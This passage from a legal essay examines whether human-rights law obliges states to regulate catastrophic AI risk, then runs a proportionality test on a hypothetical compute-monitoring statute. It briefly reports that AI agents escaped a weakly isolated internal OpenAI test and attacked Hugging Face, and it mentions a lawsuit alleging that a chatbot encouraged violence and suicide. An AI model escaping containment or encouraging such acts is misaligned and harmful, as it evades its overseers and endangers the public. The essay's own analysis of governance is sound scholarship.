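The last row matters because the Court relied on the states' own commitments when it gave them less discretion over goals. No government has promised to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe below a particular level, and there is no accepted method for measuring that risk. If governments approved an assessment from the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, as they approve the IPCC's summaries, courts would have a stronger basis for a ruling.

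The duty in *Greenpeace Nordic* to assess a project's dangers before approving it would suit AI better because it applies where the extent of the harm is still uncertain. But this duty arises when a state authorises a project. Norway licensed each oil exploration block, whereas most countries let companies train AI models without permission. A complainant would first have to establish that the state should have required an approval or assessment, and the duty to assess does not itself establish this.

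### Who could complain

A person who fears extinction would find it very hard to become an applicant in Strasbourg. Everyone on Earth faces the danger equally, so nobody could show a high intensity of personal exposure. Associations may bring climate cases on behalf of others, but the Court has not extended that rule to other dangers. The relatives of someone who died because of an attack on a hospital would have victim status in the ordinary way, as the families in *Öneryıldız* did.

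The German judges in the collider case did not treat the fact that everyone shared the danger as a ground for rejecting the complaint. The difficulty in Germany is getting a court to order anything. On 12 February 2026 the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed a complaint about arms exports to Israel from a Palestinian living in Gaza. The human rights organisation ECCHR criticises the decision in *German Federal Constitutional Court dismisses constitutional complaint against arms exports to Israel* (2026), and summarises it as holding that the state's duty to protect does not normally entitle an individual to a specific measure. Someone who wanted a court to order licences for AI training would face that obstacle even after proving the danger.

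### Danger from another country

Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so people in Europe would often need protection from systems developed abroad. On the day it decided *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights also ruled in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024). Six young people in Portugal had complained that the emissions of 33 states were endangering them through heatwaves and wildfires. They argued that the 32 states other than Portugal had jurisdiction over them because those states controlled the emissions affecting their lives.

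The Grand Chamber unanimously rejected this. Under the Convention, a state owes duties mainly to people on its own territory, with exceptions such as military control of a foreign area. If causing harm abroad were enough to create these duties, a state could become answerable to people almost anywhere in the world. The complaint against Portugal itself failed because the applicants had not first gone to the Portuguese courts.

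The same rule would prevent a patient in Lisbon from complaining to the European Court of Human Rights that France had failed to regulate an AI company in Paris. The patient could bring a complaint against Portugal, which might have to secure its hospitals or restrict dangerous services in its market. But Portugal cannot inspect a data centre in France or Texas. The state with the most power over the danger may therefore have no duty to protect most of the people at risk.

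Other human rights bodies take a broader view. Under paragraph 22 of General Comment 36, a state must control activities on its territory, including those of companies, that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people abroad. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said something similar about environmental damage in 2017. Druzin and colleagues conclude that the principle clearly covers AI. It probably does under the Covenant, but in *Duarte Agostinho* the Strasbourg judges knew of the Inter-American opinion and declined to follow it.

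Enforcing the broader rule would also be hard. China has signed the Covenant without ratifying it. The United States has ratified it but disputes that it applies outside American territory. It also has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. Druzin and colleagues add that the right to life binds every state as customary law, but a citizen would still need a court willing to enforce it.

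German law lies in between. As *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* explains, the Constitutional Court extends the duty to protect to people abroad only if the danger has a sufficient connection to German state authority and there is a serious risk of systematic violations of international law. An accident at a private AI company would rarely meet the second condition.

### DeShaney: no general duty in the United States

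American constitutional law takes the opposite approach. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers in Wisconsin had received repeated reports that a father was beating his four-year-old son, Joshua. They recorded their suspicions but left Joshua with his father, who beat him so badly in March 1984 that Joshua suffered permanent brain damage. The authorities knew at least as much about the danger as the police did in *Osman*.

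The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the county had not violated the Constitution. The Due Process Clause forbids a state to deprive anyone of life or liberty without due process of law, and the majority read it as limiting the state's own conduct, not as guaranteeing protection from private violence. A duty to protect may arise when the state has taken someone into custody, and some lower courts recognise one when officials created the danger. Neither exception would normally cover a private company's AI.

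*DeShaney* does not stop Congress from regulating AI, but it means that an American government could not defend a monitoring law by claiming that the federal Constitution obliged it to protect people from AI companies. The government would have to rely on the importance of preventing the harm, which is how American governments ordinarily defend safety laws.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

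A treaty could create duties that judges have not derived from the right to life. In May 2024, the Council of Europe adopted a Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which countries outside Europe may also join. The convention requires its parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems, before use and repeatedly afterwards. Under Article 16, they must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or ban.

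Druzin and colleagues criticise the treaty for not specifically addressing extinction. A more practical gap is that Article 3 excludes research on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. The treaty would probably cover them under this exception, but officials might recognise this only after the agents had escaped. The treaty also provides no court to which an individual could complain.

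The Council of Europe's handbook links the treaty to older human rights law, citing *Osman* for a duty to protect people from foreseeable risks. It suggests that positive obligations may require states to assess how AI systems could affect human rights and to mitigate the risks they find. The handbook does not bind judges, and its wording is tentative. But this is a modest reading of the case law, and it fits the evidence on extinction well, because a state can have good reason to study a danger without yet having good reason to suppress it.

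### Lawsuits against companies

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly known lawsuit against a state for failing to regulate catastrophic AI risk. The largest lawsuit over this risk targets companies. On 12 November, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. AP's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026) describes the aim as a freeze on AI models. According to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), the plaintiffs are particularly concerned about systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks.

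They rely on California's law against unfair competition, so *DeShaney* is not an obstacle. Other plaintiffs have sued over harm to individuals. Axios' *AI safety goes to court* (2026) reports on a father who alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and then to take his own life. Such cases could lead judges to set safety standards for companies without deciding what governments owe their citizens. Human rights arguments have also been used against AI companies, but the action against OpenAI described in Euronews' *Does AI breach human rights?* (2026) is over damage to the climate.

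The first lawsuit against a state is more likely to come from someone injured in an AI-enabled attack than from someone who fears extinction. The injured person would have victim status before the European Court of Human Rights and proof that the danger was real. They could also ask why officials who knew about the July attack had not done more.

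## A compute-monitoring law under proportionality review

A government does not have to wait for a court to order it to act on AI risks. It can pass a law, and the people who complain will then be those whom the law burdens. Consider a hypothetical statute in which a European parliament adopts three measures:

- Reporting: a developer must notify a national agency within two weeks once a training run passes 10²⁵ operations, or once it knows that the run will. It states the model's name, the computing power used and the place of training.
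- Customer checks: a cloud provider must verify the identity of any customer who rents enough capacity to reach 10²⁵ operations in ninety days. It records the customer's owners, payment details and total use, and the internet address and time of each login, and keeps these records for two years.
- Content access: the agency gets a permanent connection to large data centres, through which it can read what the chips are processing. This includes training data, code and people's conversations with AI services.

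Performing 10²⁵ operations in ninety days takes about 3,200 H100 chips. Renting them at an assumed $2 per chip-hour would cost nearly $14 million, so hardly any private individuals would have to go through a customer check.

The state has ratified the European Convention on Human Rights. If it also belongs to the EU, it would have to check whether the AI Act leaves room for national rules on the same subject, but that question concerns the division of powers rather than proportionality.

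### Existing rules and proposals

The reporting duty closely follows the AI Act. *Article 51* (European Commission) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. *Article 52* (European Commission) gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission and lets it argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), the Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public, so keeping a model in-house may not exempt a developer from these duties.

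The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

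The United States has moved in the other direction. In 2023 President Biden ordered reporting on large AI models, including foreign customers' training runs on American cloud services, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would require American cloud providers to verify every foreign customer, even one on a free trial, and to record names, addresses, payment details and the time of each login. Providers would have to keep these records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. The rule was still a proposal in May 2026.

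California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within fifteen days, but need not report each training run. A federal bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would go much further by creating an agency to monitor frontier AI systems "at all stages of the lifecycle". But St. George (2026) reported in September, in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, that Congress was not expected to vote on AI regulation soon.

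None of these existing rules gives officials continuous access to customers' workloads. The AI Office may test a developer's model, but that does not let it watch everything a data centre processes.

### How far Article 8 protects companies

Two of the three measures mainly affect companies, which have some protection under Article 8. That protection developed from *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992), in which the Strasbourg court applied Article 8 to a lawyer's office that police had searched to find out who had written an insulting letter to a judge. The court reasoned that people form many of their relationships at work and cannot always separate their professional and private lives. It added that states might be entitled to interfere more with business activities than with purely private ones.

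In *Société Colas Est and Others v. France* (2002), the Court applied the right to respect for the home to companies' offices. French competition inspectors had raided dozens of building firms on the same day in 1985 and seized several thousand documents without a judge's warrant. France lost because the inspectors had very wide powers and the law put too few limits on them. Italy lost for similar reasons in *Italgomme Pastificio S.r.l. and Others v. Italy* (2025), a case about the powers of tax inspectors.

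A company's protection is weaker than a person's. In *Bernh Larsen*, the case about the shared Norwegian server, the Court said that the state's margin was wider because the tax order targeted companies rather than an individual. It also took account of safeguards, such as the companies' right to be present when officials opened the copy. A company's best objection to monitoring is therefore that officials have too much discretion. An argument that its business is intimate is unlikely to succeed.

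### Reporting large training runs

Almost all the rights at stake in the reporting duty are the developer's. A figure for computing power reveals nothing about anyone's private life, but a competitor might use it to infer when a new model will appear. The developer's stronger complaint is therefore about property and trade secrets. A court might also assume in the developer's favour that Article 8 applies, and move directly to whether the interference is justified.

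The law is clear enough because the threshold is a number, and a developer can calculate its total by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed used and the running time. Hard cases remain, such as how to count computing that produces training data. Guidelines can help, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission's own guidelines are not authoritative, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act. The hypothetical parliament should define the count in the statute or in binding regulations, because the statute would punish developers who get it wrong.

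Protecting the public from dangerous AI is a legitimate aim, and the notification duty contributes to it, since an agency can hardly supervise large models without knowing who is training them. But notification achieves little by itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report by the organisation Pour Demain that considered the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A national agency with a handful of staff might receive notifications it has no time to follow up. That would probably not make the duty unsuitable, but it would weaken the government's case in the final balance.

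Developers might suggest California's threshold of 10²⁶ as a milder alternative. It would cover fewer companies but miss some capable models. If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a 10²⁵ run today could match a 10²⁶ run from about 27 months ago. If models of that age could already do serious harm, the higher threshold would not protect people equally well. Voluntary reporting is also milder, but the developers that most need monitoring may choose not to report.

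The fair balance favours the state because the developer already has the information, the agency must keep it confidential, and sending it causes no delay. To be safe, the statute should copy the AI Act's procedure for arguing that a particular model is harmless. Parliament should also keep control of the threshold, as *Neubauer* suggests. The AI Act instead lets the Commission amend the threshold by delegated act.

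### Checking cloud customers

The provider has to pay for customer checks, the customer loses its anonymity, and the file contains personal details of the people who own or manage the customer. Login records can also show which employees were working, when and roughly where, because they include internet addresses and times.

The closest precedent is *Breyer v. Germany* (2020). German law required telephone companies to record the name, address and date of birth of everyone who bought a prepaid SIM card. Two customers complained that this made anonymous communication impossible. By six votes to one, the Strasbourg court found no violation of Article 8. It regarded the interference as "not trivial" but rather limited, because the records did not show whom people called or where they went, and because the law regulated how officials could obtain them. A state may very probably also identify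 the few customers who rent thousands of AI chips, since that would affect far fewer people than the German law did.

*Breyer* is harder to apply to the login records, because they document how people use a service. The statute would have to say which officials may consult them, on what grounds and with whose approval. The register should also stay closed to the public. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice invalidated a rule that gave anyone access to registers of companies' owners, even though the rule's purpose was to fight money laundering.

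Checks help the agency find large users, but a customer can get around them by renting from several providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which each provider counts chip-hours and raises a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If the first warning comes at a quarter of the threshold, a customer who splits a threshold-sized run equally among five providers uses only a fifth at each and never sets it off. For this reason, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which discusses similar audits for American export controls, expects providers to need a platform for sharing information.

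Sharing makes the checks both more effective and more intrusive. The statute could limit the intrusion by letting providers share only a code and a running total for each customer, with the name revealed to the agency once the combined total crosses the threshold. Collecting no names would be less intrusive, but it would not be equally effective because the agency would not know whom to contact.

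*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) mentions the opposite criticism, raised by an American technology think tank, that customer checks cannot coexist with privacy law. This criticism seems too strong for a rule limited to very large customers, whose names providers usually know anyway. It would be much more persuasive against the American proposal, which would have required a foreign student opening a free trial account to identify herself.

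The identity check would therefore pass, but the login records are a close case. They could expose a customer using a shell company or a stolen identity, but most people whose logins the provider stores will be engineers at ordinary firms.

### Reading what the chips are processing

Content access affects far more people than the other two measures, which cover developers and customers. A large data centre may run a hospital's image analysis, a law firm's document search and a chatbot to which millions of people describe their illnesses and marriages. Everyone whose information these systems process could claim an interference with private life or correspondence, and journalists and lawyers would have additional claims. They would not have to prove that an official had read anything about them, because the Strasbourg court lets people challenge secret surveillance that could affect them if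 the national system offers no effective remedy.

As drafted, the measure fails at the first step. It specifies no grounds for inspecting a workload, requires no approval and sets no deadline for deleting what the agency copies. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the Grand Chamber considered a system that required mobile operators to install equipment letting the security services listen directly, without having to show the operator any authorisation. The judges called such a system "particularly prone to abuse" and unanimously found a violation of Article 8. A permanent connection to a data centre gives the agency the same kind of direct access.

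Even if parliament added all the safeguards that the Court required in *Big Brother Watch*, the agency would still face a technical obstacle. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) explains that Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers hold their own encryption keys and offer confidential computing, which processes data in an isolated part of the hardware that even the cloud operator cannot read. To see the content, the agency would need providers to build a way around these protections.

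The Strasbourg court rejected a very similar requirement in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). Russian law required messaging services to store their users' communications and help the authorities decrypt them. The security service wanted to read the messages of six Telegram users it suspected of terrorism-related activities. The judges accepted evidence that Telegram could help decrypt end-to-end encrypted chats only by weakening encryption for everyone, and held that this requirement was disproportionate. The cloud case is slightly different because a provider might be able to weaken protection for only some machines, but the hypothetical statute covers all of them.

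Lu reaches a similar result under the American constitution by reasoning about compelled speech. A duty to report objective figures would probably be lawful, but forcing a company to write decryption software would probably compel it to express a view it rejects. A European court could draw the same distinction between what a provider already knows and what it has deliberately made itself unable to see, though it would not reason about speech in this way.

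Necessity depends on whom the agency is looking for. If it already knows the developer, it can ask for the model and test it, as the AI Office may. This intrudes less than a stream of training data and should reveal more about the model's abilities. Content access could do better only against someone who hides a dangerous project inside an innocent-looking account. In that case, a judge could authorise an inspection of one customer's machines on concrete evidence, such as a false identity combined with an unexplained jump in use. Targeted inspection would miss some hidden projects, so the government could still argue that it is less effective than content access.

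That argument would not save the measure in the final balance, because the measure exposes nearly everyone who uses online services, has no end date, and requires no sign that a particular workload is dangerous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that monitoring can infringe privacy, and calls one method, re-running part of a customer's workload, "quite invasive". But it says the risks of dangerous AI will probably outweigh the loss of privacy in most cases. A court could not accept this as a general rule, because in a proportionality review it must assess how much danger each particular measure removes.

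### The same statute with a legal duty behind it

Now suppose the government persuades the court that it had a legal duty to protect people from AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure, the danger for which such a duty is easiest to establish. The statute stays the same.

| Step | Reporting | Customer checks | Content access | What the duty changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legality | Passes | Passes if the statute regulates use of the records | Fails as drafted | Nothing |
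| Legitimate aim | Passes | Passes | Passes | Nothing |
| Suitability | Passes | Passes, better if providers share totals | Doubtful because of encryption | Nothing |
| Necessity | Passes | Passes | Fails for known developers, arguable for hidden ones | Nothing |
| Fair balance | Passes | Passes for identities, close for login records | Fails | May decide the close case |

The state's duty to protect life has no effect on the legality test, because requiring parliament to pass a statute does not make the statute clearer. It adds nothing to the legitimate aim test, because public safety is already a legitimate aim without it. Suitability and necessity depend on facts about computers and criminals, which a legal duty cannot change. The duty can affect the review only at the fair balance stage, where the court decides how much weight to give each side.

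Alexy's formula shows how much extra weight the government would need. A measure fails if it scores above 1. Reporting can be rated as a light restriction (1), customer checks with login records as moderate (2) and content access as serious (4). The danger to life is also serious (4). If the evidence that each measure would reduce that danger is only 40% as reliable as the evidence of the restriction, and the abstract weights are equal, the reporting duty scores 1 / (4 × 0.4), or about 0.63.

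| | Reporting | Customer checks with login records | Content access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score when protecting life is an ordinary aim | 0.63 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Extra weight needed to reach 1 | None | 25% | 150% |
| Score if a duty adds 25% to the weight of life | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

If the duty were worth 25%, the narrow failure of the login records would become a stalemate, in which parliament may choose. The other two results would not change. No court has ever put a percentage on the duty. If life already outranks privacy in the abstract, that ranking would apply in the first review too, so it would not be an effect of the duty.

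The government could also solve its problem by removing the login records from the statute. The remaining check would be a light restriction, like the one in *Breyer*, and would score 0.63 without any duty to protect life. In Strasbourg, the government might not need to make that change, because the margin of appreciation could decide a close case in its favour.

### Where the duty stops helping

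If the government relied on the duty to protect life to defend content access, it would have to explain why the duty required this particular measure. It could not, because a state can also protect people by setting security standards for developers and waterworks or by requiring accident reports. If the duty did require content access, every European state without it would be in breach, and the same would have been true of compulsory vaccination in *Vavřička*.

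Parliament's freedom to choose does not excuse it from considering milder measures. One option is a chip that reports how much computing it has done, and where, without disclosing the data. Lu thinks such technology could give regulators a more detailed picture while preserving privacy. If the technology is not ready, it is not yet an equally effective alternative, and the agency can say so. But the agency should have to make that case again in a few years, and an expiry date in the statute would force it to. Safeguards are even less optional. Russia and the United Kingdom cited dangers including terrorism in the surveillance cases, and both still lost for lack of safeguards.

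The evidence also has to support the duty. If a court finds the risk of extinction too speculative to create a duty, it cannot give that risk extra weight on the basis of one. The government may still present the risk as an ordinary reason for the law, and the court will discount it for weak evidence. But the government may not use evidence about attacks on hospitals to prove a duty and then ask the judges to weigh the death of everyone on Earth, because each danger has to be weighed according to its own evidence and size.

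Under German law, a government could invoke its duty to protect life on weaker evidence if it only wanted to gather information, because the collider decision obliges the state to look for dangers early. This would support reporting and perhaps customer checks, the measures that need the least justification.

Finally, monitoring must have a plausible chance of reducing the danger. Under the standard from *Kotilainen*, the duty to protect life cannot require a useless measure, so it cannot help justify one either.

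The hypothetical statute has several gaps. Cloud records do not cover a company that owns its chips or rents them abroad. Lu notes that some harmful models need little computing power, and that an attacker can corrupt an existing model after its training. Harm may also come from running a model rather than training it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* doubts that a cloud provider could always recognize dangerous use by an unusual amount of computing.

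The agents in the July 2026 attack came from OpenAI, which every regulator already knew was training very large models. The agency would have learned nothing about the weak isolation of OpenAI's test environment from a notification that the company had passed 10²⁵ operations. Customer checks would not have helped either. A duty to report how developers contain their agents, and to report escapes at once, would fit that danger better and would hardly affect anyone's privacy. The government can still defend the reporting measure, but it should do so on the ground that the measure identifies the developers to whom such further duties should apply, and not claim that counting operations would have stopped the attack.

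The statute could be made more effective by giving the agency power to act on what it learns. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would connect identity checks to licences, so that providers had to refuse large amounts of computing to unverified customers. This would be a heavier restriction, since a mistaken refusal could stop a legitimate project, so the statute would need a quick appeal process.

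### The lives that AI might save

Opponents of the statute can also invoke the right to life. AI already helps doctors. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported breast screening found 29% more cancers than ordinary screening. More capable systems might discover new medicines. If monitoring delays such systems, people will die who could have lived, so opponents may say that the state's duty to protect life counts against the statute as well as for it.

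As a claim about legal duty, this faces the same difficulty as the claim about extinction. In *Hristozov and Others v. Bulgaria* (2012), cancer patients for whom ordinary treatment had failed wanted an experimental product that no country had authorised. The Strasbourg court held that Article 2 did not oblige Bulgaria to regulate access to such products in any particular way. Article 2 is therefore unlikely to give anyone a right to a medicine that a future AI might invent, since it gave dying patients no right to one that already existed.

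The benefit deserves full weight as an ordinary consideration, as in Würtenberger's discussion of bird flu research. A court should treat speculative cures and speculative catastrophes alike and ask for evidence of how large each effect would be and how much the law would change it.

Some measures would slow medicine more than others. Many medical systems, including those that read mammograms, need far less than 10²⁵ operations and would fall outside the first two measures. A large general-purpose model that helps with drug research would be covered, but its developer would only have to send a notification and could continue training. Customer checks might delay a new customer by a few days.

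Content access, by contrast, could hold back medical work. Hospitals and drug companies process patients' records and unpublished research in the cloud, and many would hesitate to do so if a government agency could read everything. They might keep their data on their own smaller machines or give up a project. The argument from medical benefits is therefore strongest against content access, which was already the hardest measure to justify.

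The objection that delaying AI would lead to preventable deaths is strong against measures that stop development altogether. Suppose, for illustration, that AI medicine would save a million lives a year. Delaying it by a week would then lead to about 19,000 deaths. To save as many lives in expectation, a law that caused this delay would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe killing 100 million people by about 0.02 percentage points. A one-year pause would have to reduce that chance by a full percentage point. A government could hardly prove that a law would achieve either reduction, but it needs much less proof to justify a notification requirement that delays nothing.
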